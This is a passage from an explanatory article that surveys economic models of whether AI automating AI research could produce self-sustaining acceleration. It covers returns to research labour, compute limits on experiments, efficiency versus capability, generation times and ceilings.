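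The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The one for algorithms in general is very rough. It is the median yearly improvement of 28% that Sherry and Thompson found for problems with a billion items, divided by 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. For problems with a thousand items, the median improvement was only 6% a year, which would put the ratio below 1.

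Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains not included in these figures. Better ways of using a trained model might double the ratio, and so might improvements that let AI do new things. This gives them a range of 1 to 4. But their historical data come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. To account for fixed hardware, they lower the range to 0.5 to 2, with the threshold in the middle. They conclude that an acceleration is "at least decently likely".

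The adjustments matter more than the measurements, and they are informed guesses. Counting researchers is also a poor measure of research effort because it ignores their skill and equipment. Most of the data concern the cost of training a model, but the feedback loop depends on how many copies a company can run.

Even a ratio below 1 allows a burst of rapid progress. Millions of AI researchers might shorten the doubling time for software from about six months to one or two. With a ratio of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would improve about 30-fold within a year.

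### Compute for experiments

The model above includes only labour, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments and other training runs. If the company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same computers, most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

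How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input can replace another. In the table, labour and experiments start in equal amounts and contribute equally, and then labour increases 1,000-fold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed experiments limit what any amount of labour can achieve, much as in Amdahl's law. If it is exactly 1, only half of each percentage increase in labour counts in this example, so growth would accelerate only if λ were more than twice β.

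In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One version of their calculation suggested that labour can replace experiments fairly easily, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, suggested that it can't. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

The two versions define a useful experiment differently. If researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed ability, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments every year. Labour and experiments then grow together, and neither limits the other. If an experiment is informative only when it uses a fixed share of the compute behind the best models, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments.

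Eth and Davidson think researchers can often rely on small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. However, Kaplan's rule for dividing compute looked almost ideal in small experiments and was badly wrong for large models. More careful researchers might have noticed the problem sooner, but they would still have needed some large runs to confirm it.

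### A threshold of 15% per ECI point

The model also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues split this link into two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

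(λ/β) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set λ/β to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 15 points when it grows tenfold. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the next point to come as quickly as the last.

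To estimate how much a point is worth now, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding agents did not clearly make engineers faster, but in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

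On these figures, the loop returns a little over half of what it needs to sustain itself. In the same model, a constant return of 0.56 would still eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would with outside inputs alone, but progress would slow down again if those inputs stopped growing.

Published estimates vary enough to put the result on either side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when later stages of training and use are included. With that figure, λ/β would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

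The 9% is also an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on the gain from the latest point. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero, the last point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. If the total gain had been twofold, the last point would have added 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

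Most other figures from AI companies measure something different. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but this measures how much compute they use, not what they accomplish. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with people's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. This comes closer to measuring research ability, but choosing the better of two options is only part of research.

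Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google are a reason to expect less help from agents. If agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about a quarter of an hour or less, researchers may have to check most longer tasks, so a model with a higher ECI score may save them less time than the score suggests. The agents' gains in METR's contest to speed up training also levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent.

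Cunningham and colleagues leave money out of the calibration, although it adds further loops. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. These loops are slower because chips and data centres take time to build. But the strengths of the loops add up, so growing revenue could take a company past the threshold even if its software research alone fell short.

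### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

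His model therefore divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Output on one task can only partly make up for a lack of output on another. This puts two upper limits on total research:

research ≤ L + X

research ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, X is AI labour measured in equivalent human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. But if the available chips supply only ten times as much labour as the human researchers, output can't rise more than 11-fold, even if AI can do every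 task.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both limits to rise fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, comparable to λ/β, and both returns must exceed 1.

For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls, weighting them differently, and gets a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

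He measures capability by METR's time horizon and assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. This gives a return on capability of 3.45.

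Both inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with random values from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, and only capability did in 7%. He warns that the 49% depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which is a firmer result. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

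The capability estimate may be too high. METR's results for GPT-5 contradict the assumption of a sharp cut-off, and Anthropic's internal figures suggest slower automation. Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far each was automated. In September 2026, it reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At that pace, the return on capability would be about 0.8 instead of 3.45. This comparison is rough because it covers only six months and an AI may be able to do work that users don't yet let it lead.

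Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, which makes acceleration look easier. He treats an AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions as merely more efficient, which may make acceleration look harder. His results and those of Cunningham and colleagues are both close to the threshold, but they use many of the same estimates, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

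### Generation time

When λ is greater than β, efficiency in the equation rises to infinity at a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, people have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. He calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose capability A starts at 1 and rises by A² in each round. After successive rounds it is 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. If each round takes three months, the six rounds take a year and a half. The corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity after the first three months, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

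The growth in steps is very fast, but it has no vertical asymptote. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. For example, rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on all fit into four years, and capability would then become infinite even if it grew by only one unit per round.

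Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Redesigning the program that surrounds a model can take seconds, developing a better method of initial training takes months, and creating a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest changes improve only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed.

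Eth and Davidson reply that training runs could get much shorter. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could train its next system with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. They accept that training delays would slow an intelligence explosion but doubt that the delays would prevent one.

A minimum generation time is therefore only weakly reassuring. If each round improves a system by 20% and takes two months, the system becomes three times as good in a year. If each round takes a week, it becomes about 13,000 times as good. Growth is exponential in both cases. Ord expects that growth could speed up for a while as AI shortens the rounds, then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year.

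### Ceilings and growing complexity

Steady exponential growth would also end at some point. Systems might get close to the best that their chips or type of algorithm allows, or lack data on skills that people seldom write down. Ord also considers whether a system's own size or complexity could limit growth much earlier. If every addition makes the next one harder to fit in, a growing share of the work goes into keeping the system running.

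He represents this by subtracting a second term from the growth equation. In a simple case,

increase in A per year = k·A − k·A²/K

where K is the ceiling. If K is 1,000, the second term removes 1% of the growth when A is 10, half of it when A is 500 and all of it when A is 1,000. Someone who measured progress only up to 10 would see an almost perfect exponential curve. In Jones's equation, by contrast, rising difficulty can slow progress but never stop it.

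A part of the system that AI does not improve can also impose a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process whose total compute is the sum of two necessary steps. If AI reduces the compute needed for only one step, and both initially need the same amount, total efficiency can at most double. The loop may accelerate for a while and then stall. They expect AI to help most where it can check results with little compute, as when it makes existing programs run faster, and less with new designs that need large training runs.

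AI could likewise speed up AI research without becoming much better at other work. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while progress stayed slow in fields without checkable answers.

### If the exponents change

Nearly all of these calculations assume that λ, β and the elasticities stay constant while efficiency rises by many orders of magnitude. Under that assumption, a small difference between λ and β leads to either an explosion or a lasting slowdown. The table uses the earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months, but lets β change after a thousandfold improvement.

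| Increase in efficiency | β rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | β falls from 0.6 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First thousandfold | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
| Second thousandfold | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
| Third thousandfold | 7.5 years | 3.5 years |

Someone extrapolating from measurements made during the first thousandfold improvement would predict an explosion in the left-hand case and a slowdown in the right-hand case. Both predictions would be wrong, even though the formula fit all of those measurements.

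The ratio λ/β must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows, though Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above human level. But AI's contribution to research seems to grow with each new model.

The exponents may also depend on whether compute is still growing, because many improvements in method help only at larger scale. The lowest of Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be the same at every scale, about 9% a year. If only those gains continued once compute stopped growing, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, far below the threshold. That assumption is extreme, since researchers with fixed compute would look for methods that work at that scale.

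Past data also can't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. In the example, raising β from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the time a second doubling takes by only a few weeks, while estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 9% to tenfold. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. An elasticity above the threshold is still some evidence for an explosion. He recommends also tracking whether the elasticity is rising, and suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long their generations take.
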